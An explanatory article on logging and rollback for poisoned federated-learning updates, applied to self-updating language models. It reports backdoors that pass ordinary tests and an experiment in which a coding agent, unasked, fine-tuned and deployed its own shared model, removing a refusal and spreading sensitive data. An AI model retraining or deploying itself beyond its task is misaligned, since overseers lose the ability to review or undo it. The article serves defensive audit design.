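# Update logging and rollback in federated learning, and what carries over to models that update their own weights

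## Federated learning, poisoned updates and self-updating models

Federated learning is a way to train one machine-learning model on data that stay where they are, on people's phones or inside separate hospitals and banks. A central computer, the server, sends a copy of the model to each participant, or client. The client trains the copy on its own data and sends back only an update, which is the change that training made to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The server combines the updates into one shared model, the global model, and sends that out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method and its name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, where the useful data include typed messages and private photos. Google has since used federated learning to predict the next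 word on its Gboard keyboard, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk.

The server never sees the data, so it cannot check what a client trained on. If a client turns out to have sent something harmful, the operator has only the updates to work with, if they were saved. Some servers therefore keep an update log, which stores the updates and whatever is needed to interpret, replay or remove them. In the original design, McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to store an update once the server had applied it, and wrote that updates "can (and should) be ephemeral". They also pointed out that the averaging step does not need the sender's identity. Their reason was privacy, which remains a good one, but a server built that way cannot later undo one client's work.

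### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm, federated averaging, proceeds in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current weights, wₜ. Each chosen client k trains on its own nₖ examples, often passing over them several times, and arrives at its own version of the weights, vₖ. It returns vₖ or, what amounts to the same thing, the update uₖ = vₖ − wₜ. The server then takes an average in which each client counts in proportion to its number of examples:

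wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · vₖ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · uₖ

Here n is the total number of examples that the round's clients hold. The next round begins from wₜ₊₁. Researchers call the formula in this step the aggregation rule, and a server can use other rules, such as the median of the clients' values for each weight.

Suppose three clients train a model with a single weight, which starts at 0. A and B hold 400 examples each and C holds 200, so their shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The value that best fits the client's data is 2 for A, 4 for B and 20 for C. Local training moves the weight halfway from its starting point to the client's best value, so the clients return 1, 2 and 10. The new global weight is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.2. (A plain average would have given about 4.3, because C would have counted as much as the others.) In the second round, all three clients start from 3.2 and return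 2.6, 3.6 and 11.6, and the global weight becomes 4.8.

It is not obvious that averaging models with millions or billions of weights should produce anything useful. McMahan and colleagues tested averaging by training two small networks on separate sets of 600 images of handwritten digits. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging depends on that common starting point, so the server sends every client the same model at the start of each round. Sending out the shared model is also how one client's contribution reaches all the others.

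### Poisoned updates and why they surface late

A poisoned update damages the global model or introduces unwanted behaviour into it, whether or not anyone intended harm. Client C in the example might be an attacker or a clinic with mislabelled records, and the arithmetic would be the same.

Researchers sort poisoning by its effect on the model. Untargeted poisoning makes the global model get a large share of all inputs wrong or, under the definition in *FAROS* (2026), may keep training from settling. Targeted poisoning makes the model give a wrong answer that the attacker chose on inputs that the attacker chose, while it works normally on others. The best-known targeted kind is the backdoor, where the wrong answer appears whenever an input contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, a review of the field by Nguyen,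 Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), notes that averaging over many clients can dilute a poisoned signal, and that at least one group of researchers found poisoning through mislabelled data largely ineffective for that reason. But dilution does not always prevent poisoning. In one experiment in *FedRecover*, by Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), a backdoor from 40 malicious clients worked on every triggered input, even though the server used an aggregation rule that discards extreme values.

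Severe untargeted poisoning is easy to notice because accuracy drops. A backdoor can go unnoticed for a long time because the operator's test inputs don't contain the trigger, so the global model still scores well on them. Even an honest client can have a large effect on the model that barely shows in the test score. Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Unlearning*, trained an image classifier on pictures of birds with and without one client. On that client's own training images, accuracy was 99.5% with the client and 68.0% without it. On the general test set, it was 70.7% with the client and 69.4% without it.

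Inspecting clients' updates instead of the finished model has limits. Cao and colleagues point out that methods for detecting malicious clients need to see enough updates before they can decide with confidence, and by then the model has often been poisoned. Honest clients' data also differ, so an odd update may only reflect an unusual user. According to Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, defences used during training weaken when clients' data differ greatly or when many clients are malicious. Some servers cannot inspect individual updates at all, because they use cryptographic protocols that reveal only the sum.

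The first sign of poisoning may therefore be a strange answer from a model already in use. Jia and colleagues start from the case where someone notices one misclassified input after deployment and the operator must trace it back to the clients responsible. By then the model may have gone through hundreds of training rounds since the first poisoned update.

### Rollback, retraining and federated unlearning

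Suppose that at round 300 an operator learns that client C has been sending poisoned updates since round 120. The operator has three possible remedies, which people often confuse.

Rollback means restoring an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of all the weights at one moment. Here that would be the copy from just before round 120. Rollback is quick and requires nothing from the clients, but it removes everything that happened after the checkpoint, including 180 rounds of honest work by everyone else. The server also needs to know in which round the attack began, and Cao and colleagues observe that it generally does not. A checkpoint from round 150 would still include the effects of some poisoned updates.

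Retraining without the bad contributor means dropping C and repeating all of training from the initial model with the remaining clients. In the backdoor experiment above, this cut the share of triggered inputs that produced the attacker's answer from 100% to 1%, with an error rate of 7% on ordinary test images. However, the clients, many of which are phones, must repeat all their computation and communication. Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*, add that retraining assumes the original clients are still available. In a system where people join and leave at will, some will have left.

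Federated unlearning means removing one client's influence from the global model without fully retraining it. Researchers have proposed many methods, including FedEraser and FedRecover, which reuse stored updates so that the remaining clients have less to recompute. Most of these methods are approximate, so someone has to check how much of the client's influence remains.

That check compares the unlearned model with the retrained reference, which is the model that training would have produced without the unwanted contribution. The closer the match, the more successful the unlearning method. Operators rarely have this reference, because producing it requires the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid.

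The definition of a match is less settled. Ng and colleagues ask that the cleaned model perform as closely as possible to the retrained one. Romandini and colleagues set a stricter test, requiring that an observer with the cleaned weights can learn no more about the removed data than they could from the retrained weights. They compare probability distributions rather than two particular sets of weights, which makes sense because training involves chance (which clients the server picks, which examples come first), so even two correct retrainings would produce different weights. For poisoning, the looser definition is adequate only if "performance" includes behaviour on triggered inputs, because a backdoored model can match the retrained model on every ordinary test.

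The operator cannot remove C's influence just by subtracting C's entries in the log, because each client computes its update from the model that earlier updates produced. This dependence of every later update on earlier ones is called forward coupling. The term comes from *Federated Unlearning* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020), which gives it as the reason why unlearning methods for ordinary centralised training fail in the federated case.

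The three-client example shows the effect in two rounds. The table gives each client's update and the resulting global weight, first as training actually went and then as it would have gone without C, with A and B having equal shares.

| | A's update | B's update | C's update | Global weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With C, round 1 | +1 | +2 | +10 | 3.2 |
| With C, round 2 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +8.4 | 4.8 |
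| Without C, round 1 | +1 | +2 | none | 1.5 |
| Without C, round 2 | +0.25 | +1.25 | none | 2.25 |

The retrained reference after two rounds is 2.25. Suppose the operator instead deletes C's entries from the log and adds up what remains. Round 1 correctly gives 1.5. In round 2 the stored updates from A and B, −0.6 and +0.4, average to −0.1, so the weight falls to 1.4 when it should have risen to 2.25. A is an honest client, and its second update was correct for the model it received. But C had pushed that model up to 3.2, past the value that suits A's data, so A pulled it back down. Once C's push is removed, A's stored correction is an error. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Federated Unlearning*, call the general phenomenon knowledge permeation, meaning that by the time anyone asks for a client's removal, its information has already passed into what the other clients computed.

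If the operator excludes C and carries on training, C's influence fades in the toy example, because each further round with only A and B halves the gap between the contaminated weight and the reference. In real networks, the influence can last longer. Romandini and colleagues simulated 500 clients over 100 rounds and had one leave at round 50. When all clients held similar data, the model continued to the end of the run to make better predictions on the departed client's training data than a model that had never seen them. When clients' data differed strongly, this advantage vanished after a few rounds. The experiment used ordinary data, not a backdoor, so it does not settle how long a planted behaviour would survive. It does suggest that waiting is unreliable, because whether the influence fades depends on factors the server cannot observe.

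### When the model writes the changes

A self-updating model is a deployed model that produces the training data, training instructions or weight changes used to update it. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), for example, a language model with 27 billion weights edited those weights and decided whether to submit the edit. Whoever runs such a system faces the federated operator's problem in a new form. An edit may do harm, whether because of bad data, a mistake or something worse, and the harm may be discovered only after many further edits. A partial remedy already exists. The format in *In-Cell Learning* (2026) stores a model's changes separately from its original weights, so discarding the changes restores the original bit for bit. However, this kind of rollback loses the good changes along with the bad.

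A federated learning server receives weight changes from clients, evaluates and stores them, and sometimes removes them. This section is about which of its methods still work when a model changes its own weights.

Many of those methods depend on having several contributors, which a self-updating model lacks. In each round of federated learning, several clients start from the same weights and train independently, so the server can compare their updates. Once a bad client is removed, the others still hold their own data. In the example, the server could send A and B the weight 1.5 and ask them to train again, which would yield the correct second round. A self-updating model produces all its updates itself, each starting from the result of the one before. If the second update is bad, every later update came from a model that the second had already changed, and there are no independent clients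 with their own data to redo them.

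## How a deployed model writes its own updates

Most deployed language models do not change. Their weights stay fixed, and whatever they learn from examples in one conversation is gone before the next, according to MIT EECS's article *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*. A few systems now change their own weights, in different ways. An operator who may have to undo an update needs to know what it consists of, who accepted it, what record it left and which weights it started from. If each update starts from the original weights, later updates do not depend on earlier ones, so an operator can drop one without affecting the others.

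### Training text written by the model

In one approach, the model writes the training material and ordinary training changes the weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) calls its version SEAL and each piece of material a self-edit. A self-edit is text containing sentences for the model to train on, or settings for the training run, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights).

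In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, read a short passage and listed what followed from it. A training program then used the passage and the list to fine-tune a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that keeps the changes separate from the original weights. The model then had to answer questions about the passage without seeing it.

An outer loop taught the model to write better self-edits. In each of two rounds, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The program applied each self-edit to three separate copies of the model, using a different random seed for each, and scored the copies on the questions. The model then trained on the best self-edit for each passage. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning, with the accuracy of the updated copy as the reward. It takes a lot of compute because every reward requires a fine-tuning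 run. One round needed 750 runs and took about six hours on two data-centre GPUs.

The model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any update and 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage alone. Adding the model's own sentences raised accuracy to 39.7% without the outer loop and 47.0% with it. Using sentences from GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, gave 46.3%. So a little under half of the rise from 33.5% to 47.0% came from adding the model's own sentences, and the rest came from the outer loop.

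In a second experiment, a smaller model chose only how to transform a few example puzzles into more training data, and how long and how fast to train on them. After the outer loop, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer on new puzzles, up from 20%. The test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because they were known to be solvable with good settings.

SEAL accepts or rejects self-edits only in the outer loop of training, where it uses their scores to choose which ones the model learns to imitate. After training, the program applies every self-edit the model writes. The scores depend on questions with known answers, which the dataset supplies. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own questions where none exist, but the same model would then write both the update and the test for it.

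*Self-Adapting Language Models* also tests a sequence of self-edits. The model updated itself on one new passage at a time and, after each update, answered questions about all the earlier passages. Over eight updates, its accuracy on those passages declined gradually but did not collapse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and SEAL has no mechanism to prevent it. It can mislead someone looking for a harmful update, because a model can lose an old ability through a series of updates that are each harmless.

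SEAL has forward coupling in its outer loop too. The reward for a self-edit depends on the weights it is applied to, so a score from an earlier version of the model may be wrong for the current one. Client A's stored correction in the three-client example went wrong for the same reason. To avoid this, SEAL trains only on self-edits written by and scored on the current model.

An operator who saves SEAL's self-edits can read the exact sentences the model trained on, which a federated server can never do. To reproduce the weight change, the operator also needs the starting weights, the training settings and the random seed.

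### Letting the model choose the recipe

In SEAL's main experiment, a human wrote the instruction that told the model what kind of sentences to produce. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let the model write both that instruction and the main training settings, which together they called a template. At each iteration, Qwen3-8B proposed five templates and filled each one in for 50 passages, and the program tested every resulting self-edit on a copy of the model.

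In one version of the experiment, the model also had an archive of every template tested so far, with each one's accuracy and gain. Before proposing new templates, it saw the two best and the two worst. With the archive, accuracy peaked at 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the best human-written template, which simply asked for several rewrites of the passage. Without the archive, the model did about as well as a weaker human template. In both versions, its proposals soon became nearly identical. The archive helped for a while but could speed up this narrowing.

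So far, models that choose their own recipes have not outperformed a good human recipe. Their archive still matters for rollback, because it resembles an update log that the model consults. It stores recipes and scores but no weights. If a harmful template earned a high score and the operator later restored an earlier checkpoint, the template would still be in the archive, and the restored model would read it before making its next proposal. A rollback therefore has to cover the archive as well as the weights.

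### Direct edits to the weights

Fan and colleagues removed the training step. They gave a 27-billion-weight model from the open Qwen3.5 family its graded answers to practice math problems and a Python session in which it could read and overwrite its own weights. The model could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit or to read its hidden states, the internal vectors that pass from layer to layer. The session blocked edits to the input and output layers. It also blocked the computation of gradients, which normal training uses to decide how to change each weight.

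The model's main failing was that it did not stop. In one session 80.5% of its answers ran into the length limit, while 96% of those it finished were correct. The model compared the hidden states of 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, took the direction in which they differed, and weakened that direction slightly in two matrices of layer 8:

W ← W − 0.05 · u uᵀ W

Here W is the matrix and u is a vector of length 1 in the chosen direction. The formula removes 5% of W's output along u and leaves the rest unchanged. This raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3% on 490 unseen problems, with eight answers to each. A later session produced a less targeted edit that worked better. It added 0.5 to one timing parameter in every layer of a certain type and raised accuracy to 63.8%, the 6.6-point gain that Fan and colleagues report as their main result.

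In the sessions that produced the larger gains, the surrounding software tested the proposed edit once, on reserved practice problems that the session could not read, and the model then chose whether to submit it. In the first eight such sessions, the model submitted an edit in three and withdrew in five. Acceptance therefore depends partly on the model's judgement, which can be poor. In an earlier version without the reserved problems, a related 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

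The edits Fan and colleagues describe do not accumulate, although they write that each one improves on the last. Every session starts from the base weights, and a submitted edit replaces the one before it. After session 8, the model in use was the base model plus the edit from session 8, without the session 2 edit that had gained 4.0 points. The base model also wrote every edit, so an already altered model never wrote the next one.

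This design has no forward coupling between sessions, so the operator can withdraw the latest edit and return exactly to the base model, or restore the edit from session 2. However, gains do not accumulate across sessions. Nor does the procedure ensure progress, because the tests within a session compare the new edit with the base model, not with the edit it would replace. Accuracy rose with each replacement over the eight sessions measured, but it could fall in a longer run. Fan and colleagues identify the obvious next step, which is to have the edited model run the next session on itself. This would introduce forward coupling.

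The record is a short program that names the matrices it changes. Fan and colleagues compare it to a commit, a saved code change that a programmer can inspect and revert. The program is enough to undo some edits. For example, anyone who has kept u can undo the layer-8 edit, apart from rounding error, by computing W + (0.05/0.95) · u uᵀ W, where W is the edited matrix. Other edits destroy information. In a separate test, the researchers replaced eight rows of one matrix with noise in a copy of the model, then asked the undamaged model to repair the copy. Its repair cut every unusually large weight down to a fixed ceiling. That program does not record the weights' earlier values, so undoing the repair takes a saved copy of them.

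The repair test also showed the value of a record that separates the parts of an update. The damage had reduced the copy's accuracy from 58.5% to zero, and the repair, which changed 20 matrices, brought it back to 33.0%. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%, so the other 19 changes had together lowered accuracy. The researchers could test this by running part of the repair program because it listed each matrix.

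### An update that nobody requested

In SEAL and self-rewriting, researchers deliberately had a model change itself. In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, a model changed itself during routine maintenance. Irregular ran copies of one open-weights model, whose weights users can download and host themselves. One copy powered a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code. Another powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded from the same checkpoint.

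The application translated plain requests into a query language that the researchers had invented, so it initially scored 0% on the test queries. They told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle the queries correctly. The instruction did not mention training. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, training tools and the means to deploy a new version.

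The coding agent concluded that the shared model was the problem, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version. The new model then powered the application and every future instance of the agent. Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less often when the code offered a clear fix. The more capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the files hinted at training, although they completed the whole replacement less reliably.

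Irregular then examined what else such an update could change. In one experiment, the updated model learned sensitive information and later reproduced it without access to the source. In another, the model stopped refusing a kind of request it had previously learned to refuse. Both changes reached every service that ran on the shared model. A test of only the queries the agent had been asked to fix could miss either change, just as ordinary accuracy tests can miss a backdoor.

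The same agent trained the model and deployed it, with no separate acceptance step, though each can be a legitimate engineering action. Irregular recommends that operators control whether an agent's task includes changing the model, and how someone evaluates and approves the result. The record also depends on what the operator set up beforehand. If the new weights overwrite the only copy of the old ones, no checkpoint remains to restore. An operator who saves the agent's training data for later inspection may also be saving the sensitive information, so the old privacy argument against keeping updates applies again.

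An update influences later updates most strongly on this route, because the agent that does the next maintenance task runs on the altered model. If that agent fine-tunes again, the first update has shaped both the weights it starts from and its choice of new training data.

### A guardrail that retrains from live traffic

Some companies already run a loop of this kind in production. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes SESG, which has updated a guardrail product of the Chinese company Sangfor Technologies since April 2026. The guardrail is a small model, with 1.7 billion weights, that reads the traffic of a larger language model and labels each exchange harmful or harmless.

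A round starts when security staff collect examples of a new trick for getting past safety measures, customers report a harmful topic that the guardrail lets through, or software finds a group of at least 30 conversations unlike anything in the training data. Once staff confirm the threat, an automated agent uses three large language models to write about 4,000 labelled examples, half harmful and half harmless. A second agent checks the labels and has the deployed guardrail classify every example eight times. This agent keeps all the examples that the guardrail gets wrong or is uncertain about, and only some of the easy ones, so 50–70% of the batch remains.

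A third agent trains the next version and applies a fixed rule based on its F1 score, a number up to 100 that falls with both missed threats and false alarms. The new version goes into service if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90, the round returns to the writing stage. Anything in between gets a second, corrective stage of reinforcement learning. After two failures, the case goes to the staff. In the first two months, 15 new threats came up, and the system handled 14 without sending them to the staff. A round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process.

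Ming and colleagues are inconsistent about where training starts. In their overview, it starts from the deployed version. In their account of the training stage and their experimental set-up, every round starts from the same base model and trains on all the examples kept so far. The second account is more detailed, and their results are based on it. They chose this design so that they could discard a bad round by reverting, with "no residue carried forward". It also limits forgetting. The guardrail scored 96.65 on the first new threat when it was trained on it, and 96.24 five rounds later.

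The claim about residue is too strong, though. The deployed guardrail decides which examples count as hard, and the chosen examples stay in the training set for every later round. A faulty version would therefore still affect the training data after the operator had discarded its weights. The choice of examples matters, since reversing the proportions of easy examples that the system keeps from each side raised the false alarm rate from 1.5% to 8.0% for conversations that help people gamble. Even so, passing on chosen examples ties later versions to earlier ones much more weakly than passing on weights does, and an operator who had stored the full batches could repeat the selection with a sound version.

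SESG is a borderline case of a self-updating model. The deployed guardrail shapes its own training set, but other models write the examples in response to outsiders' traffic. An attacker could try to poison the training set by sending misleading traffic, much as a malicious client in federated learning sends a bad update. Ming and colleagues keep the human confirmation step partly for this reason. Starting again from the base model is also practical here because the model is small, and the main training run takes about six hours on eight data-centre GPUs. Restarting would take far more compute for a much larger model with a training set that grows every round.

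### Federated roles and their counterparts

The client, the server and the round all have rough equivalents in these systems, although in Irregular's experiment the agent acted as both client and server. Aggregation has no equivalent, because all four systems produce one new version at a time. SESG comes closest when it pools the examples from all its rounds, but it then trains on them once, so there are no separate weight changes to average or compare.

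A self-updating model also has no equivalent of federated learning's remaining clients, who can redo their work after a removal. SESG's stored examples can partly fill that role, since the company could leave out one round's examples and retrain on the rest. However, no independent party is responsible for those examples, and the deployed guardrail helped to select them.

| Federated learning | SEAL | Self-rewriting | Irregular's coding agent | SESG |
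|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | The model, as author of the self-edit | The base model, in an editing session | The coding agent | Roughly, one confirmed threat and the examples written for it |
| Server | Training program that applies and scores self-edits | Software that runs the session and the reserved check | The same coding agent, which could deploy its own update | Agent that trains, tests and deploys the next version |
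| Round | One self-edit, starting from the current weights | One session, starting from the base weights | One maintenance task, starting from the shared weights | One threat, with retraining from the base weights |
| Aggregation (no counterpart) | None: updates follow one another | None: a new edit replaces the old one | None: the new model replaces the old one | None: one training run on pooled examples |
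| Remaining clients (no counterpart) | None | None | None | None: stored examples from other rounds are a partial substitute |

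## What gets logged, and what each record makes possible

An operator who finds a bad update months later can use only the records saved at the time. Federated learning researchers have studied what to save because a server with many clients receives far more updates than it can easily store. A self-updating model produces one update at a time, so storage is less of a problem. It is harder to decide what to save besides the weights and who should write the record.

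### Three federated logs

FedRecover, a method from Cao and colleagues, keeps the fullest log. The server saves every global model and every client's update in every round. Their tests on handwritten digits had 100 clients and 2,000 rounds, or 200,000 updates. With a model of one million four-byte weights, each update would take 4 MB and the whole log 0.8 TB. Cao and colleagues trained smaller networks, and their logs never exceeded 200 GB. They estimate that a service with a million clients, each taking part in 100 rounds on average, would need about 100 TB for ResNet-20, a small image classifier.

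FedEraser, the method of Liu and colleagues, saves updates only at regular intervals, together with the round number. They used an interval of two rounds, which halves the log. After the first round, FedEraser uses only the length of each saved update and gets the direction of the change by briefly retraining the remaining clients, so an operator who wanted the log only for this purpose could keep one number per update instead of a million. FedRecover needs whole updates because it estimates what each client would have sent by correcting what the client did send. Whole updates are also needed to find out which client caused a problem.

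Crab, the method in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), has the server store only selected updates. The server holds updates in a temporary buffer until the model's training error has fallen by 10%, then keeps the 60% of those rounds in which the global model changed most. Within each of these rounds, it keeps the 70% of clients whose updates point most nearly in the same direction as the combined update, which leaves 42% of all updates. When Jiang and colleagues kept only 30% of rounds, the repaired model was less accurate, and close to 15% of triggered inputs still produced the attacker's answer, compared with about 10% by chance in a model with no backdoor.

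The table shows all three methods for the same example, with 100 clients, 2,000 rounds and a million weights. In the first row, the server saves global models but not updates.

| Log | Updates kept | Size | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global models only | 0 | 8 GB | Return to any round |
| FedEraser, every second round | 100,000 | 0.4 TB | Removal of one client, with some new training by the others in each saved round |
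| Crab | 84,000 | about 0.34 TB | The same, starting from a later model than the initial one |
| FedRecover | 200,000 | 0.8 TB | Removal of one client, with new training by the others in only a few rounds |

Rollback needs little storage, since saving every global model takes a hundredth of the space needed to save every update. Crab reduces storage only slightly more than FedEraser does, and it discards the updates that agree least with the round's average, which may well include a poisoned one. Jiang and colleagues take a malicious client's absence from the log as a sign that it had little effect. That may be good enough for repairing the model, but an investigator trying to establish what the client did would have no copy of its update.

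### Why many servers have nothing to log

Many deployed systems could not keep such a log if they wanted to, because they use secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the sum of a round's updates. Researchers at Google proposed the original version in 2017. According to *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022), it has five rounds of communication:

1. Each client publishes a public key. Any two clients can then compute a secret number that they share and the server does not know.
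2. Each client splits its own secrets into pieces and distributes them among the other clients. A large enough group can put a secret back together, and a smaller group learns nothing about it.
3. Each pair of clients expands its shared number into a mask, a long list of random-looking values with one for each weight. One client of the pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. The clients send the server only the masked results.
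4. The clients check that they agree on who is still taking part.
5. The remaining clients send the server the pieces it needs to deal with anyone who dropped out, and the server adds everything up.

Take the first round of the three-client example, in which the updates were +1 from A, +2 from B and +10 from C. Suppose that the masks are 7 for A and B, 4 for A and C, and 5 for B and C. In the formula that *DisAgg* (2026) gives, the later client of each pair adds the mask and the earlier one subtracts it. A sends 1 − 7 − 4 = −10, B sends 2 + 7 − 5 = 4, and C sends 10 + 4 + 5 = 19. The total is 13, which is also 1 + 2 + 10, and none of the three numbers on its own tells the server anything about the update behind it. (For a weighted average, each client scales its update before masking it.)

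If C disconnects after the pairs have agreed on their masks, the values that A and B added for C no longer cancel. A and B then give the server their pieces of C's secret, which the server uses to compute and remove the leftover masks. But if C was only slow and its masked update arrived later, the server could remove the masks from that update and read it. *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains that each client therefore also adds a private mask of its own. For any given client, the others help the server remove either the shared masks or the private one, but not both.

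A server that uses this protocol can log each round's sum, but this is redundant if it saves every global model, because the difference between successive models already gives the sum. The operator can still roll back, but if someone later identifies C as malicious, the operator has no record of C's +10 to examine or correct for. The masks hide attackers' updates as well as honest clients', and *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that an attacker can submit any values behind them.

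Google's system for training models on Android phones kept no individual updates, even without secure aggregation. Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*. A typical round used a few hundred phones, and the server added up their updates in memory, writing nothing to permanent storage until it had the total. An intruder in the data centre could not steal a log of each phone's updates, they write, "because no such logs exist". Secure aggregation added protection in case someone could read the server's memory.

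The system logged operational data. Phones reported their device model and software version, how long training ran, how much memory it used and any errors. The server recorded how many phones it accepted and rejected, how long each phase took and how much data moved. The phones took part anonymously, and none of these records identified a user. The server relied on an Android feature to check whether a device and its app were genuine, but Bonawitz and colleagues concede that this would not stop someone from steering a model with a large number of genuine phones. An operator who discovered a backdoor could not identify the phones it came from.

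A fuller record is realistic when the clients are a few known institutions. GovTech Singapore's *Training, Evaluation, and Model Management*, a government guide to federated projects, recommends a registry that lists each model's version, code, configuration, participants and test results, and the version to return to if it fails. With this registry, a team could find out which models a hospital helped to train, restore an earlier one or retrain without that hospital. It could not run FedEraser or FedRecover, because they need individual updates, which the registry does not include.

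### The risk of a stored history

Updates can reveal the data behind them, which is why Google's server kept so little. Cao and colleagues discuss this risk for their own log and explain that it depends on when an attacker gets into the server. The log adds no risk if nobody breaks in, or if the attacker is there before training starts and can read every update as it arrives. If the break-in comes after training, the log may expose information that would otherwise have been gone. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work. This case matters most, though, because a log is useful only if the operator keeps it long after training, and an attacker has all that time to steal it.

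Their analysis also assumes that the server is honest. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PDLRecover*, object that both FedRecover and Crab hand the clients' whole history to a server whose operator may be curious about it. PDLRecover has no central server. Each client splits its updates into shares and distributes them among the other clients, so that only a large enough group can reconstruct an update. The estimation step in recovery mostly adds and scales numbers, which the clients can do on the shares without first reconstructing anyone's update. But enough clients must still be available when the operator needs the history.

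### What a self-updating model's record needs

The operator of a self-updating model can usually log the training data as well as the weights. The operator can use these records to find the update that introduced a fault, revert to the weights from before that update, or replay later updates without it. Each use requires different information.

| Item in the record | Finding | Reverting | Replaying |
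|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference | Rebuilds each version for testing | Undoes the update | Checks the repeated result |
| Parent version | Gives the order of updates | Identifies the weights to restore | Gives the starting point |
| Training data | Can be searched for the fault | Not needed | Needed |
| Prompts that produced the data | Help explain why the model wrote it | Not needed | Needed if the model is to write the data again |
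| Random seed and data order | Not needed | Not needed | Needed for a close repeat |
| Optimizer state | Not needed | Needed to resume training from the restored version | Needed if the run continued an earlier one |
| Test results | Show when a behaviour appeared | Help in choosing a version | Show whether the repeat behaves the same |
| Approver | Can explain the decision | May have to authorise the return | May have to authorise the new version |

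The optimizer state consists of running averages that many training algorithms carry from one step to the next. If an operator restores old weights but keeps the newer averages, the next training steps will still reflect the discarded updates. Even a complete record may not reproduce the weights exactly, because rounding makes the same training steps give slightly different results on different hardware (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021, *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*). Replaying the record therefore can't replace a saved copy when the operator needs the exact weights.

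The size of that copy depends on how the update changes the model. For the 27-billion-weight model in the experiments of Fan and colleagues, a full difference has 27 billion entries and, at two bytes each, takes up 54 GB, the same as another checkpoint. Fewer than 15 of these differences would fill the 0.8 TB that FedRecover's log of 200,000 small updates takes up.

A LoRA adapter is far smaller because it represents the change to a d × d matrix as the product of two thin matrices, d × r and r × d, and so stores 2dr numbers instead of d². Suppose all 27 billion weights sat in 5,000 × 5,000 matrices and r were 16. Each pair of adapter matrices would have 160,000 entries instead of 25 million, or 0.64% as many, and the whole adapter would take about 350 MB. A thousand updates would take 54 TB as full differences and 0.35 TB as adapters. Some direct edits are smaller still. The one that weakened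 a single direction in layer 8 needs only a vector and a few lines of code, which take up kilobytes.

### Can anyone read a weight update?

A reviewer may not be able to make sense of a stored update. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, argues for this reason that self-improving systems in regulated lending should never change their weights. A bank's supervisor expects each change to have a cause, a test result, an approver and a way to undo it. Akhtyamov objects that a weight update is "not decomposable into named changes", so the supervisor has no list of differences to read. He would let a system edit only its harness, meaning the instructions, tool-handling code and choice of ready-made components around a fixed model.

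His log of those edits is tamper-evident. The software hashes each version of the harness, producing a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes. Before any edit goes live, the software records the old and new hashes and the test result. It also records rejected edits. Each record includes the hash of the one before it, so deleting or reordering records breaks the chain. Akhtyamov checked all 540 logs from his experiments, which held 43,814 records, and every chain was intact.

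Someone who controls the whole log could rewrite the hash chain from the start and compute new hashes without being detected, unless another party holds a copy of the latest hash. The chain can show that nobody has altered a record since the software wrote it, but not that the record was true. Akhtyamov distinguishes a log that makes changes reviewable from one that makes behaviour reproducible. For example, the same harness can behave differently after the provider of a hosted model changes that model. Akhtyamov's experiments were also simulations in which a program picked edits from a fixed menu. A language model that rewrites its own instructions in free text might produce changes that are much harder to review.

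Akhtyamov also makes a legal argument. Under the EU AI Act, credit scoring of individuals is a high-risk use, and the obligations for it apply from December 2027. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider defined in advance and documented do not count as a substantial modification. A company can list in advance the harness edits its system may make, but it would be much harder to specify what a weight update may do. No supervisor has yet reviewed his reading of the Act.

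Some weight updates can be broken down. Each edit in Fan and colleagues' work is a program that specifies the matrices it changes, and SEAL's self-edits are plain sentences. For either kind, an operator can log the cause, the test, who approved it and how to undo it. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how companies keep updating language models, proposes similar records. It recommends evidence logs of what changed, when, why, who approved it and what effect it had, and a note with each release that lists changes in the data and training objective, safety-relevant changes and any loss of ability. It also recommends storing changes as separate versioned pieces, such as adapters, and being ready to roll back. These are proposals, and the survey offers little evidence of how many companies follow them.

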